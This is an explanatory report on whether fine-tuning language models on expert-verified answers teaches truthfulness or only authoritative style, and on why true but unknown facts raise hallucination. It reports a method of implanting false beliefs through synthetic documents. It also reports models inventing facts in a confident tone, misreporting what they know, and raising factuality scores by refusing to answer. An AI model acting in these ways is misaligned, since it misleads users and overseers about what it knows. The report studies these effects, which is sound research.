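# Does expert-verified training text teach language models truthfulness, or only its style?

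## What truthfulness, honesty, calibration and style mean, and how fine-tuning works

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit a very large collection of text. They then train it further on a much smaller set of example answers, so that it answers a question instead of just adding more text to it. Developers pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and journalists to write or correct some of these answers. In this report, expert-verified text means text whose factual claims a qualified person has checked against sources before training.

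A model trained on careful writing might learn to be careful, or it might learn only an authoritative style, with an assured tone, precise detail, citations and technical vocabulary. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of one model on checked and unchecked versions of the same text, with style and prior knowledge held equal. No published study seems to have done this. The evidence comes from partial tests, and interpreting them requires being clear about what training rewards and what "truthful" can mean for a program.

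### Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word (strictly the next token, a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model with further training, gives two tidy sentences with the exact dates of Bush's time in office. Both models name Bush correctly, and most of the difference between their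 answers is in the form.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers assemble pairs of a prompt and a target answer, and train the model to reproduce the target word by word. If *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the words of the target, and *P*_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a word, then training lowers this quantity, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

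Lowering the loss means raising the sum of the log-probabilities of the target's words. A word to which the model gives a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a word at one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Lambert explains that developers use the same formula in pre-training, but that in fine-tuning they normally leave the prompt's words out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions.

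The inputs to this formula are the prompt, the target and the model's own probabilities. It has no term for whether the target is true or whether anyone has checked it. If someone changed one digit of a year in the target, training would push the model just as steadily toward the wrong year.

Researchers use this when they want a model to believe something false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) had a model write 10,000 documents for each of 25 facts, including news articles and textbook passages written as if the fact were true, and then ran a single pass of ordinary next-word training on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used the same kind of training and found that, as a side effect, the trained models rated documents about their own implanted subject as more realistic than the original model had.

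Truth may still have an indirect advantage, because scattered errors contradict one another and are harder to predict than a single consistent account. But this advantage comes from consistency rather than truth itself. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found, in a controlled setting, that the training objective did not filter out falsehoods that agreed with each other. If a whole panel of experts shared a mistake and repeated it throughout a dataset, a model would presumably learn it as it would any fact.

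In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that even pre-training on error-free data leads to hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate, and the classifier will often be wrong about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything or recited its training text verbatim would avoid these errors, but it would do poorly at the goal of pre-training, which is to match the whole distribution of language.

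Adapting a pre-trained model to a task through fine-tuning takes very little data compared with pre-training, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model fine-tuned on expert-verified answers has therefore already been trained on far more text than any team of experts could check.

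### What one checked sentence can teach

In an invented example, the prompt is "When did the Marrowby bridge open?" and the target is "The Marrowby bridge opened on 14 May 1931, according to the county council's minutes." An expert has found the entry in the minutes.

Lowering the loss on this answer means making its words more probable, and many different changes to the weights would do that. The model could store this bridge's date, become more likely to reply with just one complete sentence, or stop using words like "probably". It could start giving an exact date after "opened on" for any bridge, followed by "according to" and the name of an official record. Or it could learn to state a date only when it has good grounds for one, as the expert did.

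The loss is a single number that does not separate these lessons. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) write that factual SFT examples carry two intertwined signals, showing the model how to answer and requiring it to produce particular facts. They add that SFT shapes when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confidently it presents its claims.

There is some reason to expect a model to learn the form more easily than the rest. Suppose the dataset holds a thousand such sentences, each about a different obscure bridge. Learning the date of one bridge lowers the loss on only one example, while learning to write "opened on", a day, a month, a year and "according to" lowers it on all thousand, and on a sentence about a new bridge too. The new bridge's year is still as hard to predict as before, because the other examples contain no information about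 it.

The careful habit is the least visible in the text, because the checking happened elsewhere. The expert may also have cut a sentence about the bridge's architect after finding no record of one, but the finished example doesn't show the cut. The habit could become visible only across many examples, if experts wrote exact answers about well-documented subjects and vague answers, or admissions of ignorance, about poorly documented ones. Even then, the pattern would follow what the expert's archive supports, which may differ from what the model has learned. To imitate the habit properly, the model would need some internal signal of its own reliability. It may well have one, since Kalai and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model's internal activations carried information about whether its answers were right. The model could therefore learn the habit in principle, but the loss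 doesn't single it out.

### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

People use these words loosely, and a claim that some training method "improves truthfulness" can mean four different things.

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right. Truthfulness is the tendency to state what is true and avoid stating what is false, so it also depends on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Two models can be about equally accurate but differ greatly in truthfulness. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

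Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it internally represents as true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, state the distinction in logical form. A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true. It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S. It is "undeluded" if, whenever it believes S, S is true. (Whether a language model has beliefs is a matter of dispute; the usual working substitute is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise.)

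If a model learned the wrong date for the bridge from a guidebook in its pre-training text, and now answers "1913" however anyone puts the question, it is honest but wrong. Checked text could help by supplying the right date. If a model instead answers "1931" when asked plainly, but writes "1893" when a user wants a brochure advertising a Victorian bridge, it has the correct information but misreports it. More facts would not help that model, and Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The MASK Benchmark* that models trained with more computation were more accurate but no more honest. They also complain, with some justice, that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy, so a better-informed model passes for a more honest one.

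Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model gives answers such as "1931, but I'm only about 30% sure", and three in ten of the answers it gives with that confidence are right, it is well calibrated even though most of those answers are wrong. A model that is right nine times in ten but sounds certain every time is accurate but overconfident. Calibration can also conflict with avoiding false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a base model whose probabilities match its training text will produce some false statements even under ideal conditions, and that later training reduces them but makes the model less calibrated.

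Evans and colleagues also noticed that, under their own definitions, a system that believes nothing and says nothing is perfectly truthful, honest and undeluded. The same loophole exists in the way researchers score real systems.

### Checking claim by claim

A long answer is rarely entirely true or entirely false. In a 2023 sample of biographies by ChatGPT, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Researchers therefore split a text into single factual claims and check each against evidence, which is called claim-level checking. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most widely used version, which checks biographies written by models against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average score of its biographies, not counting refusals.

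Suppose a model writes a short biography of the engineer who built the Marrowby bridge. It contains ten claims: birthplace, year of birth, schooling, two employers, three bridges, a medal and a date of death. The reference source supports seven of them, so the biography scores 70%. If the model instead writes only the four claims it is most reliable on, and the source supports all four, the score is 100%. This version leaves out the three unsupported claims, but also three true ones that a reader might have wanted.

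Refusals can similarly raise the score without any change in the model's knowledge. Suppose the model also writes about a more obscure engineer, and two of its ten claims are supported. Its average over the two biographies is 45%. If it refuses to write the second biography, Min and colleagues' formula drops that prompt from the average, and the score rises to 70%. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported, which raises the score to 85%.

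Becker and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on ordinary human-written answers and asked it for 500 biographies. It refused four and scored 34.1. After training on the same answers cut down to claims the base model could recall, it refused 252 and scored 76.4, while its supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The share of supported claims in the biographies it did write rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but those biographies were probably easier, because the refusals were almost entirely for people about whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy about when to respond. A user may well prefer that policy, but it is different from writing the same biographies with fewer mistakes.

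Min and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised reporting the abstention rate (how often a model declines to answer or says it does not know) and the number of claims alongside the score. Some researchers do report counts. For example, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists an average of 14.4 correct and 22.0 wrong facts per biography for a base Llama 2 model with a score of 39.1.

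The score has other limits that matter for checked text. It weights all claims equally, so an error about a medal lowers it as much as an error about a cause of death. It measures only whether the reference source supports each claim. This relies on the assumptions that support is beyond debate and that the source does not contradict itself, which suit biographies better than medicine or politics.

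Checking a text claim by claim can separate substance from style, which a reader's impression cannot do. Min and colleagues examined PerplexityAI, which searches the web and cites what it finds, and found citations on 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. In that sample, a citation was almost no help in judging whether a sentence was right.

### What each hypothesis predicts

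The superficial alignment hypothesis is a well-known precursor of the view that fine-tuning teaches mostly style. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and later training selects the format in which to use it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the hypothesis precise in terms of the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a chosen level of performance on a task. For some tasks, about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong. His main evidence is that base models learn long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests after reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, developers score the model's own answers and make the high-scoring ones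 more likely. This is evidence against the hypothesis as a claim about all later training, but it is weaker evidence about SFT, which Lambert himself describes as largely teaching format.

Even if the hypothesis is right about SFT, it does not settle whether SFT can make a model more truthful. The rule "give a date only when the internal signal for it is strong" is short, so a model that already had such a signal could in principle learn the rule from very little training. The change would be superficial in Zhou's sense but would still make the model more truthful. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured program length on mathematics, translation and following instructions, so their results leave this possibility open.

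The two hypotheses predict different results. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on checked answers about bridges and then ask it about birds and medicines. If it has learned truthfulness, it should make fewer false claims on those untrained subjects at a similar level of detail. Its confidence should also track its accuracy, and it should hedge or refuse mostly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it has learned only style, its answers about birds should take on the tone, exact dates and citations of the training answers but contain as many errors as before. A third possibility is that errors become rarer only for the bridges in the training set, in which case the model has learned some useful facts about bridges but no general habit.

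Truthfulness and style can change together. For example, a model might make 30 false claims in every hundred before training and hedge 20 of them, then make 25 after training and hedge none. By error count, it has become more truthful. But a reader who discounts hedged claims would accept 10 false claims before training and 25 after.

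## Why training on true statements can increase false ones

An expert who checks a training answer establishes that it is true, but usually doesn't know whether the base model has already learned the fact. In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that training a model on correct answers can teach it to make things up if it hasn't already learned the facts in them. UC Berkeley's recording of the talk is titled *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

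### Schulman's argument

According to the online magazine The Decoder, Schulman described the base model in his talk as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts built up in pre-training. Fine-tuning teaches the model to read from this graph and write out an answer. Suppose one training question asks for the genre of Star Wars, and the target answer is "Sci-Fi". The base model has that fact, so training teaches it to look the fact up and report it. Another question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the target is "Solo". If the film is missing from the graph, the model has nothing to look up, and training teaches it to name a film anyway. Both target answers are correct, but the annotators who write them don't know which facts are in the graph.

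Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expanded on this argument by asking what a model learns when it is trained on the correct answer to a question it cannot answer. It may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, because developers want it to answer questions outside the training set. Or it may generalise, and learn to give answers without having the facts. Goldberg added that training one model on another's answers does not solve the problem. The second model has learned different facts, so it learns to invent some answers, and may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered.

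Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, had reached much the same conclusion from the mathematics of imitation. Someone who writes an example answer acts on information *h* that the model may lack. A model that imitates the writer as closely as possible gives an answer *x* the probability

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

In practice, the model guesses what the writer knew and writes as confidently as if it had the same information. The experts who wrote the training answers always gave a year rather than writing "I don't know". If the model assigns equal probability to twenty opening years for the Marrowby bridge, its lowest-loss policy is to write the experts' sentence with one of those years in it, each 5% of the time. It will be wrong 19 times in 20, in the experts' tone, and Gao stressed that nothing in the output marks the guess.

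Some readers of Goldberg's essay were unconvinced. One commenter pointed out that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, so it could add "Solo" to the graph. Another asked for experimental evidence and cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, co-written by Schulman, in which fine-tuned models hallucinated less than base models. The request for evidence was fair, since the argument was still a conjecture.

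### Known and unknown facts in PaLM 2-S

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time, and short factual questions generated from the database Wikidata. Before training the model further, they asked it each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next word and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

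| Category | What the base model did | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but some random answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
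| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Next they built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. Every target was the correct answer according to the database, so the training data was closer to expert-verified text than in most experiments in the field. The test questions covered facts outside the training set, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

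The more Unknown facts a training set held, the worse the model did on the test, but how much worse depended heavily on how long training lasted. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the Unknown ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training there, deleting the Unknown facts from the training set hardly changed its accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned the whole set, and its accuracy had dropped in proportion to the share of Unknown facts.

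They summarised the pattern in a linear regression. Let |*D*| be the number of facts in the training set, and let *N*_kn and *N*_unk be how many known and Unknown facts the model has learned from it so far:

$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

Suppose a training set is half known and half Unknown facts. When the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the Unknown ones, the two fractions are 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set, and the formula gives an accuracy of 39.8%. Once the model has learned everything, both fractions are 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4%. For fully learned sets of only known or only Unknown facts, it gives 44.2% and 28.6% respectively. The measured accuracy for the half-and-half set was 43.0% at its peak and 38.8% at the end, so the formula gets the size of the drop about right, but its values are two or three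 points too low. The formula describes one model's runs on one dataset, and its coefficients can't be assumed to hold for others.

The averages understate how much the model lost. After 50 passes on Unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had got right with every prompt. At its peak it had answered 95.6% correctly. The effect also appeared on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, where the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. For example, learning where obscure places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without drawing on its knowledge, much as Schulman had predicted.

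Unexpectedly, the best training set consisted of MaybeKnown facts. The model reached a peak accuracy of 43.6% with this set, against 40.5% for HighlyKnown, 39.2% for WeaklyKnown and 37.5% for Unknown. Nearly all the advantage over the HighlyKnown set came from test questions that were themselves MaybeKnown, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Practice at retrieving half-remembered facts seems to carry over to other half-remembered facts. This bears directly on whether fine-tuning teaches only style. All four sets had the same format and only true answers, so the differences must come from how their facts related to what the model already knew.

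This should concern developers who buy expert-verified text. They presumably hire experts for subjects on which their models do badly, and the verified facts in those subjects are the most likely to be Unknown.

### Longer answers

Gekhman and colleagues warned that their findings still needed testing on longer text. *FLAME*, from the same year, tested longer text but did not sort facts into known and unknown. In it, Lin and colleagues wanted a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write more accurate biographies, so they first fine-tuned it on more accurate examples. To produce these, they connected the base model to a search tool, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4, and had it write biographies of 500 people. They then tested the fine-tuned model, without the search tool, on a separate set of 183 people. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on biographies that the base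 model had written without the tool.

They also tried preference training (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In one version, the preferred biography came from the model with search and the rejected one from the model without it. In another, both came from the model without search, and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred.

| Training | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
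|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with examples in the prompt) | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on search-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, better over worse of the model's own | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, search-based over the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate text produced the less accurate model. With SFT the gap was only 2.2 points, which would be weak evidence on its own, but the preference result is much stronger. In preference training, the model learns from what distinguishes the better biography in each pair, and here the difference was largely in details that the model had no means of supplying. It could still imitate the presence of detail. It went from about 36 claims per biography to about 48, with no increase in supported claims.

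Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human-written answers to 3,200 varied instructions. Its score on biographies fell from 53.1 to 44.7. Supported claims rose from 15.3 to 21.1 per biography, while unsupported ones nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8. Part of this change may reflect the prompt, which included five example biographies for the base model and none for the fine-tuned model. A fairer comparison is with a copy fine-tuned on the base model's own answers to the same instructions. That copy scored 48.5 on biographies. It also did better than the model trained on human answers on a second set of factual instructions (42.0 against 38.6), but slightly worse on a third (53.3 against 54.4).

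The final method used human answers for instructions such as "tell me a story" and the model's own answers for instructions that require facts. It then added preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy. The resulting model scored 47.9 on biographies, against 42.3 for the ordinary procedure, and followed instructions about equally well. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta fine-tuned on proprietary data, scored 33.2, with 43.6 unsupported claims per biography.

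None of this work tested strictly verified text, since almost half the claims in the search-based biographies were unsupported. But it did show that training on more factual text can make a model's output less factual, and Lin and colleagues explained this the same way Schulman did. Developers noticed this problem, and Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta aligned the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pre-training.

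### Interference between similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main 2024 finding on newer models but challenged its explanation. They trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy rose to 93% in the first pass or two, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning itself was harmless in this setting.

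Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of the damage. If the model learns to answer without knowledge, as in Schulman's account, any facts it doesn't know should do similar damage. If it runs out of room to store facts, the damage should depend on how many new facts it learns. If new facts disturb old ones stored nearby, the damage should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old.

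To separate these causes, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned every new fact in both cases. After it learned a million facts about places with city-like names, its accuracy on real facts outside the training set had fallen 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

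A shortage of storage can't explain this, because both sets had the same number of facts. A general habit of guessing doesn't explain it well either, because both sets were equally new to the model. Kaplan and colleagues also tested intermediate cases, replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with fragments of identifiers. Training on 10,000 new facts led to a loss of 7.2 points with one piece replaced and 3.8 with two, compared with 10.3 for intact names and 2.1 for pure identifiers. The loss was larger when the base model's internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities.

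Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links names to answers. Inside the model each name is a vector, a long list of numbers, and similar names have similar vectors. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" adjusts the memory so that Bergadena's vector leads more strongly to Greece. The same adjustment changes the score that Greece gets as an answer for Milan:

$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) \approx \eta \cdot c \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

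Here η is the size of the training step, *c* depends on the answers involved, and the last factor measures the overlap between the two names' vectors. Suppose that for Milan, Italy's score is 2 units higher than Greece's, and that each new Greek place would add 1 unit to Greece's score at full overlap. Greece would overtake Italy after three such places if the overlap were 0.7, but only after more than twenty if it were 0.1. In practice the new facts involve many different countries and their effects partly cancel out, so the damage builds up more slowly, and it takes longer to reverse answers that started with a wide lead.

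Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that this account is qualitative. They measured an average similarity to real cities of 0.71 for the city-like names and 0.45 for the identifiers. If those figures are used directly, their formula predicts that a million identifiers would do more harm than ten thousand city-like names, but in the experiment they did less. The theory correctly ranks the kinds of name when the number of facts is equal, but it can't yet be used to predict how much a model will forget.

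The practical worry with expert-verified text is that real new facts look like Bergadena, because newly documented drugs and obscure politicians have names similar to those of other drugs and politicians.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. In self-distillation, they first trained the model for one pass on known facts so that it learned the format, and froze a copy. They then trained it on known and Unknown facts together, with an added penalty for departing from the copy's word probabilities:

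$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term measures how far the two sets of probabilities diverge, and λ sets how much it counts. Adding this term cut the loss on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well as before. Penalising changes to the model's weights worked far less well, which fits the idea that the harm comes from particular shifts among answers rather than the overall amount of change.

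The other remedy was to train only part of the model. Attention layers carry information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word's vector separately and appear to store many factual associations. Training only the attention layers gave 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts and 93.1% on the known facts kept out of training, but the model learned just 1% of the Unknown facts. Training only the feed-forward layers caused about as much forgetting as training the whole model.

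They then tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only in passing. They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, which has another AI model choose between pairs of answers.

| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Answers preferred on AlpacaEval | Accuracy on known facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
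| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

With this more realistic data, ordinary fine-tuning left the model less than three points below its starting accuracy, but 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any of the runs. The much larger losses in the laboratory come from training sets containing many new facts.

Of the two remedies, training only the attention layers keeps the form of the experts' answers but discards almost all the new facts they checked. Self-distillation keeps those facts, at least as answers to the training questions, but the model may not be able to use them elsewhere. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) found accuracy of up to 80% on questions similar to the training data, but 0% on questions about newly introduced entities with uncommon names and 0% on questions that required more advanced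 reasoning. Those results come from one experimental setting, but they are a reason not to assume that a model can use a fact just because it was trained on it.

### Forgotten, or only harder to reach

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found evidence that a model can recover much of what it loses in fine-tuning without retraining on the lost facts, which would be impossible if fine-tuning had overwritten them. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and used continued pre-training to teach a small Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of them. They used half of those 2,000 people for the known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

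When Dang and colleagues trained on known facts for three of the attributes and unknown facts for the fourth, accuracy on the fourth fell by more than half. Accuracy fell by about 1% on the other three and by about 9% on real Wikidata facts, which had no examples in the training set to limit the loss. These drops came after only three passes through the data, so stopping early protects less than the 2024 results suggested.

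Dang and colleagues also found that a small number of unknown facts did more damage when the training set had no known facts of the same kind. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that unfamiliarity within one kind of fact drives hallucinations more strongly than the overall share of new facts. Verified text on a specialist subject that is entirely new to the model would be close to the worst case.

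The damage was easy to reverse. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and put a small portion of known facts at the very end. When the known facts made up 5% of the data, the model recovered much of its lost accuracy, and at 20% it came close to a model trained only on known facts. The known facts concerned different people from those in the test, so they could not have retaught the model the test answers. Those answers must still have been in the weights, but the model had become worse at retrieving them.

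After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering and relied more on the rest of the question, which may explain why it gave more false answers. A model that partly ignores the name in "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" will still produce a plausible major. Training on known facts at the end restored the model's attention to names. This evidence is correlational because Dang and colleagues observed attention and accuracy falling together but did not change attention directly.

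### What remains of Schulman's account

Schulman was right about the outcome. Training a model on true answers that lie outside its knowledge can make it less accurate, as experiments on several families of models have now found. Full fine-tuning does add the new facts to the graph, as the commenters replied, but it does so slowly and makes the model less accurate on other facts.

His mechanism has held up less well. If every answer given without knowledge taught a general habit of invention, training on a million random identifiers should have done serious damage, but it did almost none. His mechanism could still be right if the habit is narrower, so that a model learns to guess only about names resembling those in its training set, and training on Loc_fcfb46ee doesn't affect its answers about Milan. This would also predict the graded results for partly city-like names. Kaplan and colleagues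 have some evidence against this narrower version, because the internal representations of real places shifted about twice as far during training on city-like names as during training on identifiers. That favours interference, though a learned habit of guessing would presumably change the model's internal representations too.

A more important limitation is that the identifier experiment measures only whether a model still correctly answers questions it used to get right. Schulman was most concerned about questions the model could never answer, where it might have admitted ignorance but has learned to guess instead. In the main experiments of 2024 and 2026, every training target was an answer, and the scoring gave no credit for declining to answer.

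In one test, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown facts and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones per hundred questions, with the rest declined. The model trained on the true answers got 43 right and 57 wrong, so it was less truthful despite being more accurate. The training sets differed only in their answers to the Unknown questions, and each model evidently learned from them whether to guess or decline when it didn't know.

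Schulman's account therefore still describes what a model does at the limits of its knowledge, but interference better explains why a model loses facts it already had.

### From short answers to long prose

Most of the precise evidence comes from questions with answers a few words long, where the model either knows the fact or doesn't, and must answer either way. Schulman called long answers the harder case because they typically mix right and wrong statements. But Becker and colleagues list controlled studies that found the same harm in long-form writing and in single claims within instruction data.

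The direction of the effect seems to carry over to long prose, but the claim counts in *FLAME* suggest that the mechanism differs. In the pilot with the smaller model, the number of supported claims per biography stayed between 12.7 and 15.4 under every kind of training, while unsupported claims ranged from 20.7 to 34.9. The larger model stated more correct facts after training on human answers than before. Neither result looks like forgetting. Both models seem to have learned how much a biography should say from writers who knew more, and to have guessed where they lacked facts. Schulman's explanation therefore probably accounts for more of the effect in long prose, and interference for less, although nobody seems to have run the identifier experiment on biographies.

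This also limits how far the reassuring 2024 result on early stopping applies. A model needs many passes to memorise an obscure fact, but it can learn the expected length and detail of an answer almost immediately. Stopping early would protect its existing knowledge but wouldn't prevent it from giving more detail than that knowledge supports.

Evidence from real specialist models is consistent with harm but much less controlled. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, had models write 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 academic concepts and checked the claims against survey papers. Models fine-tuned on scientific text had a median score of 0.632, compared with 0.667 for general-purpose models, and their wording was slightly more assertive. The gap was small and varied between models. One scientific version of Qwen3 scored 0.605,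 down from 0.671 for the original, while two scientific versions of the Tulu models scored about the same as their originals. The models also differed in training method and data, and nobody measured which facts were new to each model. In a pilot, the automatic check agreed with human judges barely more often than chance.

Another reason for caution is that the controlled experiments used models that were small or are now old. A stronger base model already holds many facts that were Unknown to PaLM 2-S, which should make ordinary fine-tuning data safer. This would help less when a developer hires specialists to write about what the model still gets wrong.

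## Choosing training text by what the model already knows

If a true statement can do harm when the base model hasn't learned it, developers need to check each claim in a training answer against the model as well as against sources. Becker and colleagues call a claim supported if outside evidence backs it, and known if the base model can recall it. One of their training answers correctly says that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. They asked the base version of Qwen 3 4B about this in five different ways, twice each, and all ten answers were 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The 85% claim is therefore supported but unknown. A training answer of 27% would have been false, even though the model already gives that figure.

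Becker and colleagues use the term knowledge-aligned fine-tuning for any method that limits training answers to known claims. They compared four such methods, two that start from the model's own answers and two that start from human answers.

### How the methods select claims

The simplest is the method from *FLAME*, training on the base model's own answers, which assumes that the model mostly uses facts it knows.

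Evidence Rewrite adds a fact-check. As in *FLAME*, prompts that need no factual knowledge keep their human answers. For the other prompts, the base model drafts an answer and then expands it. A second model, gpt-4o-mini, splits the draft into claims, compares each one with the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer using only the supported claims. If too few claims are supported, the new answer is a refusal.

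Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, start from human answers and remove the claims about which the base model is least certain. Human answers can be surprisingly obscure. One in a well-known training set cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that certain brain cells migrate, a reference that few models will have learned. For each word *x* in a claim, their method, UNIT, looks at the alternatives that the model considers likely. It compares the probability of those that keep the claim's meaning with the probability of those that contradict it:

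$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - \prod_{x \,\in\, \text{claim}} \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}$$

Suppose the target contains the claim that the Marrowby bridge opened in 1931. After "opened in", the model assigns probabilities of 20% to 1931, 30% to 1913, 10% to 1893 and 40% to "May". "May" neither repeats nor contradicts the year, so the calculation leaves it out. The three years total 60%, so the ratio for 1931 is 20% divided by 60%, or one third. If the model gives every other word a probability of 100%, the claim's uncertainty is two thirds. UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and another model rewrites what is left.

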